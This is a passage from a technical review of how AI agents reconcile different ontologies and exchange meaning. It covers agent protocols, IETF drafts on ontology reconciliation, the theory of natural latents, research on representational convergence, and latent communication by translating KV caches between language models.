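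The simulated agents had only one meaning to express and always learned new words correctly. The simulations show how a group can settle on one name for a concept its members already share, but not what happens when their concepts differ.

### What current protocols fix and leave open

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect language models to outside tools and data. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. Both companies have since handed their protocols to bodies within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google did so in June 2025 and Anthropic in December 2025.

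In MCP, a tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema listing its inputs and their types. In A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. Other agents can then send it tasks and receive results without seeing its memory, its reasoning or the tools it uses. This lets companies connect their agents without exposing how they work, but a partner cannot look up what the agent means by a term.

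Both protocols deal mainly with the first three layers. A schema can require a rental request to include a field called "vehicle type" and list the permitted values, but it can't ensure that two companies classify the same vehicles as sedans. For that, the agents rely on the descriptions and on their models' knowledge of English.

Agora, which researchers at the University of Oxford proposed in 2024, lets agents write some of their own rules for communicating. Two agents can start by exchanging messages in ordinary language. If they often need the same kind of exchange, they agree on a protocol document, a text that specifies a format for it. They can then handle these messages with ordinary code, which is cheaper than having a language model read each one. The document can explain terms as well as formats, but two models may still interpret the explanation differently.

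### A translator that two agents build

*Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the meaning of terms. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The current version is dated 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. It is an individual submission by engineers at Huawei, Ciena and Telefónica, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

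The draft concerns systems that manage telecommunications networks and store information in different data models. A language-model agent represents each system, and the two agents work in four stages:

1. **Lift.** Each agent writes out the ontology implicit in its system's data model.
2. **Mediate.** The agents compare their ontologies in conversation, using descriptions, examples, counterexamples and reference documents. They can also put questions to a human expert.
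3. **Generate.** Each agent produces a translator, an ordinary program that converts messages from one data model to the other.
4. **Validate.** The agents translate sample records into the other model and back again, and check that each record returns unchanged.

After that, the translator handles messages without a language model. The agents resume the conversation only if a data model changes or the translator can't handle a message. As in ANEMONE, they agree only on what the task requires. For example, an auditor might ask whether the equipment behind a service is in a particular region, which the usual messages don't show. The agents can add the terms needed to answer and drop them afterwards.

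In their draft, Janz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of difference between systems. Two systems may use different names for the same thing, which calls for a dictionary entry. They may organise the same information differently, which calls for a structural conversion. Or one may have a concept that the other lacks, in which case Janz and colleagues prefer that the agent without the concept add it to its own ontology and record the change. ANEMONE's agents, in contrast, never change the concepts they reason with. Adding concepts can preserve more information, but a mistaken or malicious explanation could then affect how the agent represents its own network, so Janz and colleagues require authorisation for such changes.

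*Reasoning Agents, Rethought Data Structures* (2026), a presentation of the proposal, describes a demonstration with two existing data models of the same optical network. Matching terms by their names pairs "NodeEdgePoint" in one model with "tunnel-termination-point" in the other, but the first is the end of a link and the second is the head of a tunnel. The agents reject this match after comparing definitions and examples. They also find that "node-rule-group" and "connectivity-matrix" correspond, although the names have nothing in common.

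### What a round trip can miss

The validation stage can miss errors that cancel out when a record is translated and then translated back. Suppose two rental agents wrongly match "sedan" with "hatchback" and "hatchback" with "sedan". A record for a sedan becomes a hatchback in the other system and a sedan again on its return, so every record passes validation even though customers get the wrong car. The agents that used inconsistent signals for the light and the switch succeeded in much the same way.

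Translations that are good enough can also fail the round-trip test. If one system has the term "car" but no term for "sedan", then "sedan" becomes "car" and cannot be translated back, although the translation is sound and, by ANEMONE's definition, lossless. The test shows whether a translation preserves distinctions, but not whether it preserves their meaning.

Janz and colleagues acknowledge that a match can be correct in form and still wrong in use. Agents can run a stronger check when both can identify the same object without relying on the disputed terms. If both have a record of the vehicle with a particular registration number, they can compare how each classifies it and immediately see the swapped labels. In the demonstration, the agents match individual devices by their network addresses, attributes and connections, but only after they have matched the types. These common objects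 serve the same purpose as the articles that the news agents could all open.

### Fixed formats or conversation

Engineers disagree about how much of this to settle in advance. Zhang and Wang favour explicit rules. Their Internet-Draft (an IETF working document), *Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents*, defines classes and properties that agents must use, a negotiation procedure, and rules for aligning different ontologies, so that agents in different fields can interpret messages predictably.

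There is good evidence that agents benefit from explicit formats. A required coordinate format would have prevented the mix-up between the two Grok-3 agents in the maze. The mix-up was an example of the collaboration gap, which free conversation did not close. Developers can also test a fixed format once and reuse it, while free conversation can fail in a different way each time.

Agreed formats do not remove the problem either. The two data models in the demonstration come from established industry bodies and describe the same kind of optical network, but one represents it as a single network with several layers, while the other uses a separate network for each layer. Engineers who follow either standard correctly still need a translator. Janz and colleagues add that no standard model anticipates every new instrument or every company's extensions, and that writing translators by hand is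 a substantial and recurring cost.

Some language models can also establish terms well, as o3 did in its opening messages in the maze. That supports letting capable agents settle their terms in conversation, but it does not show how often they would match two whole ontologies correctly.

Researchers measure how well a system matches terms by its precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct matches that it finds. If an agent proposes 100 matches and finds 90 of the 120 correct ones, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%. The ten wrong matches are usually more dangerous than the 30 missing ones, because an agent that finds no match can ask for help. A fixed translator would also repeat each wrong match in every message that uses the term.

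Since 2023, researchers have used language models to judge possible matches, to assist older matching programs, and to write definitions for comparison. The field's regular evaluation campaign compares such systems, but Janz and colleagues note that this work has mostly concerned large published ontologies, especially in biomedicine. The agents they propose would have to match smaller, local ontologies and make the difficult decisions that older tools leave to a human reviewer. They present the uses of their method as sketches and do not report its precision or recall, the most important measurement for deciding whether to leave these decisions to agents.

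The two positions overlap, since Zhang and Wang include a negotiation procedure and Janz and colleagues also want standards, though less extensive ones. A companion draft, *Reference Lexicons for Reconciliation* (Janz and Peters, 2026), proposes shared reference lexicons. According to the presentation, each entry gives a concept a permanent identifier, its common names, a broad category, a definition and one typical example. Each system keeps its own account of how the concepts relate. To connect 20 systems, developers or agents have to link each system's terms to the common lexicon, and they can derive the 190 pairwise translations from those 20 sets of links.

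A lexicon helps only with concepts that both agents have or can acquire. Janz and colleagues accept that sometimes no explanation will work, because one agent has no basis for the other's concept. They require agents to report such cases instead of inventing a match.

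## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Before two agents try to build a translator, it helps to know whether an accurate one can exist. The simplest case is an exact match between two ontologies. Suppose two players take turns to pick different numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in another form, as a grid of the numbers shows:

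| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of a 3×3 magic square. So one player can try to collect three numbers that add up to 15 while the other plays tic-tac-toe on the square, and nine shared words, one for each move, are enough for them to play each other. For example, "f" can mean the number 2 to one player and the top left square to the other, and neither needs to know how the other pictures the game.

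The players still have to agree on which number stands for which square. Rotating or reflecting the grid gives eight ways to match numbers with squares, all consistent with the rules, so players who worked out a matching separately might choose different ones. The matching also works only for this game. If the target changed from 15 to 16, the player who does sums would have to change very little, but the other player would have to memorise eight new winning sets of squares, none of which is a line.

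### Natural latents

Most ontologies do not match this neatly, but two agents may still make the same predictions. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when translation is guaranteed between agents that predict alike but use different latent variables. A latent variable, such as the bias of a die, is a quantity that an agent does not observe but uses to explain what it observes.

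Suppose Alice and Bob both observe *X*<sub>1</sub>, the first 500 rolls of a die, and *X*<sub>2</sub>, the next 500. Each has a model with its own latent variable. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables:** both agents give every combination of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> the same probability.
- **Mediation:** the latent Λ explains everything that the two observations have in common. For an agent that knows Λ, one observation carries no further information about the other, so *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
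- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, and the bias of the die comes close to being one. It mediates because the first 500 rolls help predict the next 500 only through what they reveal about the bias. It is nearly redundant because either batch gives almost the same estimate of the bias.

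Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both their latents mediate. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Alice's latent is also redundant.

Redundancy is enough because it means Alice's latent can be calculated from either *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub>, and the two answers always agree. Given Bob's latent, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent, so the two answers are independent too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's latent must determine the value of Alice's.

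Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as a latent. *X*<sub>1</sub> mediates trivially, since an agent that already knows *X*<sub>1</sub> learns nothing more about it from *X*<sub>2</sub>. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. By the same argument it must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub>, and together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

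If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so translation works in both directions. Otherwise, translation is guaranteed only from Bob's latent to Alice's, because Bob's may contain details that Alice's lacks.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real observations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. If ε<sub>med</sub> measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and either observation alone leaves at most ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

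*H*(Λ<sub>Alice</sub> | Λ<sub>Bob</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when someone knows Bob's. Small violations of the conditions therefore cause only small errors in translation.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose one agent thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias and another only in terms of the more common side. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε<sub>med</sub> is 0. The majority in the first batch follows exactly from that batch, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, since their two batches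 may well have different majorities. The bound is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so an agent that knows the bias can nearly always work out the majority.

The reverse translation fails because a majority of heads is compatible with almost any bias above one half. The majority is also not a natural latent, because if the first batch contains 900 heads, the second probably contains about 900 too, and the majority alone cannot explain that.

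### Identical predictions, different concepts

Agreement on predictions is not enough for translation. Suppose that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are two lights that each show 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time:

| | Second light shows 0 | Second light shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First light shows 0** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **First light shows 1** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Alice treats the first light as the underlying fact and the second as a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. Bob does the opposite. Both models produce exactly the probabilities in the table, so no number of observations can favour one over the other. Both latents also mediate. Yet the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once Bob's is known is

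0.9 log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9) + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

This is almost half of the single bit that Alice's latent contains. The best translation available treats Bob's 1 as Alice's 1, and it is wrong one time in ten.

Neither agent could have avoided this by choosing a better latent. An exactly redundant latent requires a feature of the first light that always matches a feature of the second. All four combinations of the lights occur, so the only such feature is a constant, and a constant cannot explain why the lights usually agree.

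More evidence can make a concept translatable. The same table would result if a hidden switch set both lights and each light showed its position wrongly about 5% of the time. With nine such lights on each side and independent errors, the majority on either side would be wrong about the switch only about once in 23,000 cases. The switch would then be nearly a natural latent, and any agent with a latent that mediated between the two sides could infer its position. Agents that want translatable words should therefore name things that leave plenty of evidence in more than one place.

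### What the guarantee requires

Natural latents often do not exist, even approximately. When they do, the agents must already agree on how to divide their observations. Dividing 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches of 500 works much better than treating each roll separately, because a single roll reveals little about the die's bias. An agent that describes a maze by cells and one that describes it by corridors might not agree on any division.

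The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not what it is. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The agents could use shared examples for this, as the news agents did.

Another difficulty arises when the agents' predictions are only nearly the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the message comes out unchanged, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>50</sup>. Their predictions therefore differ by only about 50 bits under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty because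 he sees no relationship between the message and the output to explain, so the two latents differ by a million bits.

A commenter on the post replied that Alice and Bob really have very different beliefs about the world, and that agents trained on slightly different data would probably not differ in this way. That seems right for many cases, but it means a small KL divergence is not a safe test of whether two agents' concepts correspond. The post also gives a way to construct latents for which a bound holds, though the bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

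A natural latent is a single quantity shared by all the observations, whereas real concepts come in layers. *Condensation* presents a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that covers layered concepts. For example, in a set of points clustered within larger groups, one latent describes each cluster and another describes each group. If two agents organise their latents perfectly by the theory's standard, each of one agent's concepts is a function of the other's matching concept and the broader concepts above it. Perfect organisation requires any one observation to be enough to determine every latent that applies to it, which is a demanding condition similar to redundancy.

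### Mapping one ontology onto another

An earlier proposal gives a way to translate between ontologies but does not guarantee the translation. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology with a better one and has to translate its goal into the new one. In the paper's example, the agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between.

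De Blanc's method looks for two maps, one from the new ontology to the old and one back. Each map turns a cell into a set of probabilities over cells in the other ontology. The maps are good if either model can stand in for the other. To predict a move in the five-cell corridor, the agent should be able to translate its position into the four-cell model, make the move there and translate the result back. If *T*<sub>4</sub> and *T*<sub>5</sub> give the effects of a move in the two models, φ maps five cells to four and ψ maps four to five, this means

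*T*<sub>5</sub> ≈ ψ *T*<sub>4</sub> φ

The same should hold in the other direction, and for what the agent sees as well as for how it moves. A program starts with random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch. The best of ten runs gave these results:

| Cell in the five-cell corridor | Match in the four-cell corridor | Chance of returning to the same cell after a round trip |
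|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 28% |
| 4 | 3 | 72% |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 100% |

The agent's goal carries over as hoped, because only the right end of the new corridor matches the right end of the old one. The middle cell is much more likely to come back from the round trip as one of its neighbours than as itself, although De Blanc describes the round trip as nearly recovering the original information. An agent whose goal was to stand in the third of the four cells would give full value to the fourth of the five and about half value to the middle one.

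Two agents could use the same method to match their ontologies if they had the same possible moves and sensor readings, but agents from different developers may share neither. The method also returns its best map even when no good one exists. De Blanc called it ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and hoped others would find better solutions.

### Translating only what the task needs

Agents may not need to translate every concept. The news agents explained a concept only when a conversation required it. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (Mastrogiovanni, 2026) gives a mathematical criterion for when agents can stop aligning their representations.

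In the paper's example, two robots watch an object move towards a hand-off point. One robot estimates the object's distance and speed, and the other estimates the time remaining. Both can convert their estimates into a predicted arrival time, but comparing the predictions gives them only the difference. Predictions of 5 and 3 seconds differ by the same amount as predictions of 6 and 4, so the robots cannot use the comparison to detect an error that shifts both predictions equally.

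If the robots only have to act at the same time as each other, a shift common to both predictions is harmless and they need no further information. If they have to act when the object arrives, they could agree perfectly and both miss it. They then need what Mastrogiovanni calls an anchor, a piece of information from the environment. Suppose the object passes a landmark that is known to be 4 seconds from the hand-off point. The first robot can use this to correct its prediction, and the second robot's prediction can then be corrected using the known difference between the two.

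In general, the agents' evidence is sufficient if any two situations that would produce the same evidence also lead to the same result in the task. Otherwise, the agents need at least one anchor for each independent way their representations could vary that affects the task but not the comparison. The robots need no anchors to match each other, but at least one to meet the object.

An even weaker signal may be enough. If the first robot learns only that its prediction is within 1 second of the true time, and the two predictions differ by at most half a second, the second robot's prediction must be within 1.5 seconds of the true time. Neither robot knows its exact error, but both will succeed if the task tolerates errors of up to 1.5 seconds.

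This argument considerably reduces how much two agents must share for a single task. An agent that handles many tasks will need more distinctions, because a shift that is harmless in one task may matter in another. The analysis covers only two agents, has no experiments, and assumes that the agents can convert their estimates into a common quantity. Both robots in the example know what an arrival time is, but agents with different ontologies may not share such a concept.

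### Whether trained networks converge

Translation would be much easier if separately trained systems tended to develop similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think this is what normally happens, based partly on the work of Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images.

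Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. A vision model represents each image as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For every pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of the image and of the caption, and counted how many they had in common. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

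Later results support some form of convergence, at least among models that read text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a program that translates between the representations of different text models without paired examples, which requires the representations to share some structure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers do not agree on what the models are converging towards.

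The strongest evidence against the hypothesis concerns images and text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test with far larger collections. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in one of 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may simply be the only other car. When there are many cars to choose from, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. The two models therefore group items into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

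Overlap was much higher between models of the same kind, staying between 35% and 62% in the larger collections. Six language models from different families ranked which captions were most alike among images in the same category, and their rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. So two language-model agents from different developers probably share a good deal of fine structure, while a text-based agent and a robot that learned from camera images may share only the broad categories.

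Researchers also disagree about how to measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in the representations, and networks with more layers give more chances to find a matching pair of layers. To correct for this, they shuffled which examples were paired between networks, measured the similarity that remained, and used it as the zero point. After this correction, measures of overall structure mostly stopped showing a trend towards convergence. The overlap of nearest neighbours still showed the trend, although the distances between neighbours did not match.

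Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can distort the result. They studied centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares the whole pattern of distances in two models. In one family of language models, the correction changed the score's trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The chance level had grown faster than the score, so subtracting it reversed the trend. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall structure is still an open question.

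*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports the view that models converge in how they relate items, both to nearby items and across the whole collection. It measured the wider structure using the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by a vision model and a language model joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the comparison of nearby items.

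Similar representations do not ensure similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they converged in how they processed their input but not in how they reached decisions. Untrained, randomly initialized models had a centered kernel alignment (CKA, a measure of how similar representations are) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared architecture. But the CKA expected by chance depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses, and training can change that number, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

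Theory gives some support for convergence between models that make the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a class that includes most language models. Such a model turns an input *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), has another list *g*(*y*) for each possible output *y*, and gives *y* a probability proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)). If two models give exactly the same probabilities for the same set of outputs, and their lists are varied enough, then a single matrix *M* translates one model's representations into the other's:

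*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *M* *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)

Nielsen and colleagues proved that there may be no matrix that translates one model's representations into another's if the models' probabilities are only nearly the same, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose that two image classifiers are almost certain of every answer, but one represents cats as similar to dogs and the other represents them as similar to lorries. Both give a picture of a cat a probability of nearly 100% for "cat". They differ only in the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers, which hardly affect the KL divergence, so it can be close to zero even when no such matrix exists. The researchers found similar mismatches between real image classifiers that performed about equally well, although wider networks had more similar representations in experiments with artificial data. Developers therefore cannot infer from similar test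 scores that two models' concepts correspond, and have to check a translation on examples.

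## Passing internal states between different models

If developers can translate one language model's internal numerical states into another's, two agents could send each other these states instead of text. This is called latent communication.

### Hidden states and key-value caches

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer, the token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that describes the token in its context.

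To take earlier tokens into account, most models compute a key *k* and a value *v* for each token in every layer. The current token has a query *q*, and the layer gives each earlier token *t* a weight that depends on how well its key matches the query:

weight of *t* ∝ exp(*q* · *k*<sub>*t*</sub> / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a key. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The key therefore determines when a token is relevant, and the value determines what it contributes. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. A model that receives a cache it can use continues as if it had processed the text itself.

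### Reasons to skip the text

A token carries about 15 bits of information, while a hidden state has room for about 40,000, according to figures cited in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An experiment in *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the extra capacity holds useful information. The researchers gave a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept them in the cache. The question's words were the same with or without the examples, but after the model had read the examples, its internal states for those words contained some information from them.

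Text also takes time to write. When one small model helped another by sending an 80-token message, the whole exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 to write the message. Sending a translated cache instead took 445 milliseconds in total.

Fu and colleagues measured these times on a single processor, where moving a cache takes little time. Sending one between companies could take much longer. The cache of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model takes up about 147 kilobytes per token, as Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) note in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*. A 1,000-token cache would therefore take more than a second to send over a one-gigabit connection, while the text would arrive almost immediately.

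### Why a raw cache is useless to another model

One model may have 16 layers and another four, so most layers of the first model's cache have no counterpart in the second. The two models' keys and values may differ in length. The models may also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the cache entries do not line up.

Even when all these match, the same numbers mean different things in different models. Each model starts training from random values and learns its own directions, so a direction that marks plural nouns in one may mark something unrelated in another. Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* that these differences grow with depth because every layer builds on the one before.

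In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) tested this with pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have the same shape. The receiving model answered multiple-choice science questions from the sender's cache alone, or from a weighted average of the sender's cache and its own. In the text condition, the sender wrote a one-sentence hint. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Sender and receiver (billions of parameters) | Receiver alone | Sender's cache only | Best average | Text hint |
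|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 4 | 87.0% | 83.5% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| 4 → 8 | 91.2% | 39.2% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| 1.7 → 0.6 | 52.7% | 24.4% | 61.1% | 59.4% |
| 0.6 → 1.7 | 73.9% | 23.7% | 74.7% | 70.3% |

When the cache was replaced outright, two of the four receivers did no better than guessing, even though all the models came from one family. The 4-billion-parameter model was a striking exception that could not have been predicted from the cache shapes. Averaging helped every receiver, most of all when the sender was the stronger model. Khare chose the best weights after seeing the results, which slightly overstates the benefit, but in the first pair averaging beat the receiver alone at every weight tested. The method needs no training, but it requires identical cache shapes, which models from different developers will rarely have.

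### Translators for one pair of models

Cache-to-Cache trains a translator for each pair. The system works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text and build their caches.
2. The system turns each of the receiver's tokens back into text and splits that text with the sender's tokenizer, so that it can match the entries. If one token matches several, it uses the one that covers the most text.
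3. It matches the layers from the end, pairing the last with the last, and so on.
4. For each pair of layers, a small neural network combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's own. A switch learned in training can turn this off for layers where it does not help.
5. The receiver answers from the combined cache.

Fu and colleagues left both language models unchanged and trained only the small networks, on 500,000 examples from a general collection of instructions and answers. Across models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the method scored about 3% to 5% higher on average than exchanging text and was 2.5 times as fast.

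In this design, the receiver has already read everything the sender has, so it gets only a second opinion. But agents usually communicate because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, compared these situations by having Qwen3-4B send its cache, which has 288 groups of keys and values, to a copy of itself. When the copy could also see the question, it scored 88.3% on school mathematics problems with ten well-chosen groups and 91.7% with all 288. Its accuracy stayed low without the question, even with 150 groups.

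Chen and colleagues therefore trained their translator in two phases. In the first phase, which lasted 30,000 steps, both models read the same text, and the translator learned to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have built. In the second, which lasted 2,000 steps, it learned to produce caches that let the receiver answer questions correctly, sometimes with the question in view and sometimes without. The second phase used three sets of mathematics and science questions.

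The experiments covered all six sender-receiver pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the 8-billion-parameter model sent its cache to the 4-billion-parameter model, the receiver solved 81.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems without seeing the questions. When it received a text message instead and could see the questions, it solved 63.2%, and the exchange took about five times as much computation as sending the cache.

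Results were weaker outside the training tasks. When both models saw the question, text beat the translated cache on general knowledge in all six model pairs and on medicine in five. The researchers also sent caches between models from different developers, from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model to Qwen3-4B. With the question hidden, the translated cache beat text on the three tasks used in training but lost on the three others. The translator had apparently learned more about conveying the kinds of question it was trained on than about conveying information in general.

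### When each model knows only part of the answer

*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that each hold half the evidence. Both see the question, but one might read a paragraph about a film and the other a paragraph about its director. Their tokens can't be matched because the texts differ, so the system, XKV, condenses both caches into a short joint memory. Each position in the receiver's cache then retrieves relevant information from that memory and adjusts its keys and values.

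XKV connected three small models: Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, Google's Gemma-3-1B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Over five sets of questions, the six pairings of different models averaged 52.5 points out of 100, against 49.1 when the sender wrote a message. When pairs of identical models were included, XKV was 6.8 times as fast as text. But text scored higher when Llama, the largest model, sent to Gemma. The comparison favours XKV somewhat, because its translator was trained on correct answers while the text exchange involved no training.

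Du and colleagues' system, Interlat, sends the hidden states from one model's last layer to another model, which learns to read them. In one test, a Qwen model planned household tasks in a text-based game and a Llama model carried them out. Llama completed 71.4% of tasks of a kind it had not seen in training. When the same Llama received written plans instead, it completed only 60.8%, but a Llama trained on written plans from the start completed 70.8%. Most of the apparent advantage of hidden states over text therefore disappears when the model receiving text is trained to use it.

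### Translating through a common space

Separate translators become impractical as the number of models grows, just as they do with ontologies. *N* models need *N*(*N* − 1) translators, one for each direction between each pair. If each model instead has one adapter into a common space and one out of it, 2*N* adapters are enough.

| Models | Translators for every directed pair | Adapters for a common space |
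|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 11 | 110 | 22 |

With a common space, adding an eleventh model to a group of ten requires two new adapters instead of 20 new translators. Dery and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed such a system so that the developer of a new model can train its two adapters while all the others stay fixed. The common space has no layers of its own, so each outgoing adapter, which carries information from the common space to a model, distributes that information over the model's layers.

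The experiments used small versions of Google's Gemma-2, with 100 to 400 million parameters. In one, a model specialised in Spanish read the beginning of a text, and a model specialised in Russian continued it in Russian from the translated cache. The adapters were trained on 10 million matched pairs of Russian and Spanish texts. The system also connected models that had started from different random values, and a 100-million-parameter model predicted text better with help from a 400-million-parameter one. These models all shared a vocabulary, and the two specialists came from the same parent model.

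The common space has done much worse with models from different developers. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When Llama's cache was passed to Gemma through the common space, Gemma answered 14.0% of questions correctly, compared with 43.4% when it read the text itself. However, their version of the method also scored zero between two copies of Llama, the easiest case. Dery and colleagues had found that sending a model's cache into the common space and back could improve that model's predictions, so the failure may be partly due to how Lee and colleagues trained the adapters.

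Their own method again uses one translation system per pair, but each system has several translators and chooses among them for every token. It scored 57.6% on average, which is 95% of what the receivers scored by reading the text. They also found that the choice of layers matters, because an error introduced in an early layer spreads through all the later ones, while too few layers remain to correct an error introduced near the end.

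### Using the image input

Many models can read images as well as text. They convert an image into lists of numbers and insert these among the tokens, so they already accept input that is not words. *Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this image input to pass messages between models.

Each model gets a codec, a pair of small networks that write and read messages. The researchers train each codec using only its own model. They show the model a text in the ordinary way and record its internal state and next-token predictions. They then give it the same content through the image input and adjust the codec until the model reacts in the same way. Afterwards, all the models encode the same collection of texts, called anchors, and the researchers use a simple linear calculation to find maps between each model's messages and those of one reference model. Ten models need ten codecs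 and 18 maps, one in each direction for each of the nine models other than the reference.

The test used four small models from different developers in six teams. In each team, some models planned, criticised and refined a solution, and the last wrote the answer. The teams were on average 6.0 percentage points more accurate and 1.69 times as fast when they passed internal states as when they exchanged text, over nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, medicine and programming. Speed and accuracy both improved in 36 of the 54 combinations of team and problem set. With a weaker form of training, a team of Gemma and Qwen models lost accuracy on six of the nine sets, although another team gained accuracy on all nine.

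### Models with different kinds of memory

Most of these translators assume that both models store keys and values for every token, which is going out of date. Kvedaras and Rasymas examined seven leading families of downloadable models in November 2026 and found that all except Meta's had moved their newest model to a different storage method within a year. Some layers in these models store one compressed list of numbers per token. Others store only a single table of fixed size, which is updated as the model processes text. Translators can't convert such a table token by token because it doesn't keep the tokens separate.

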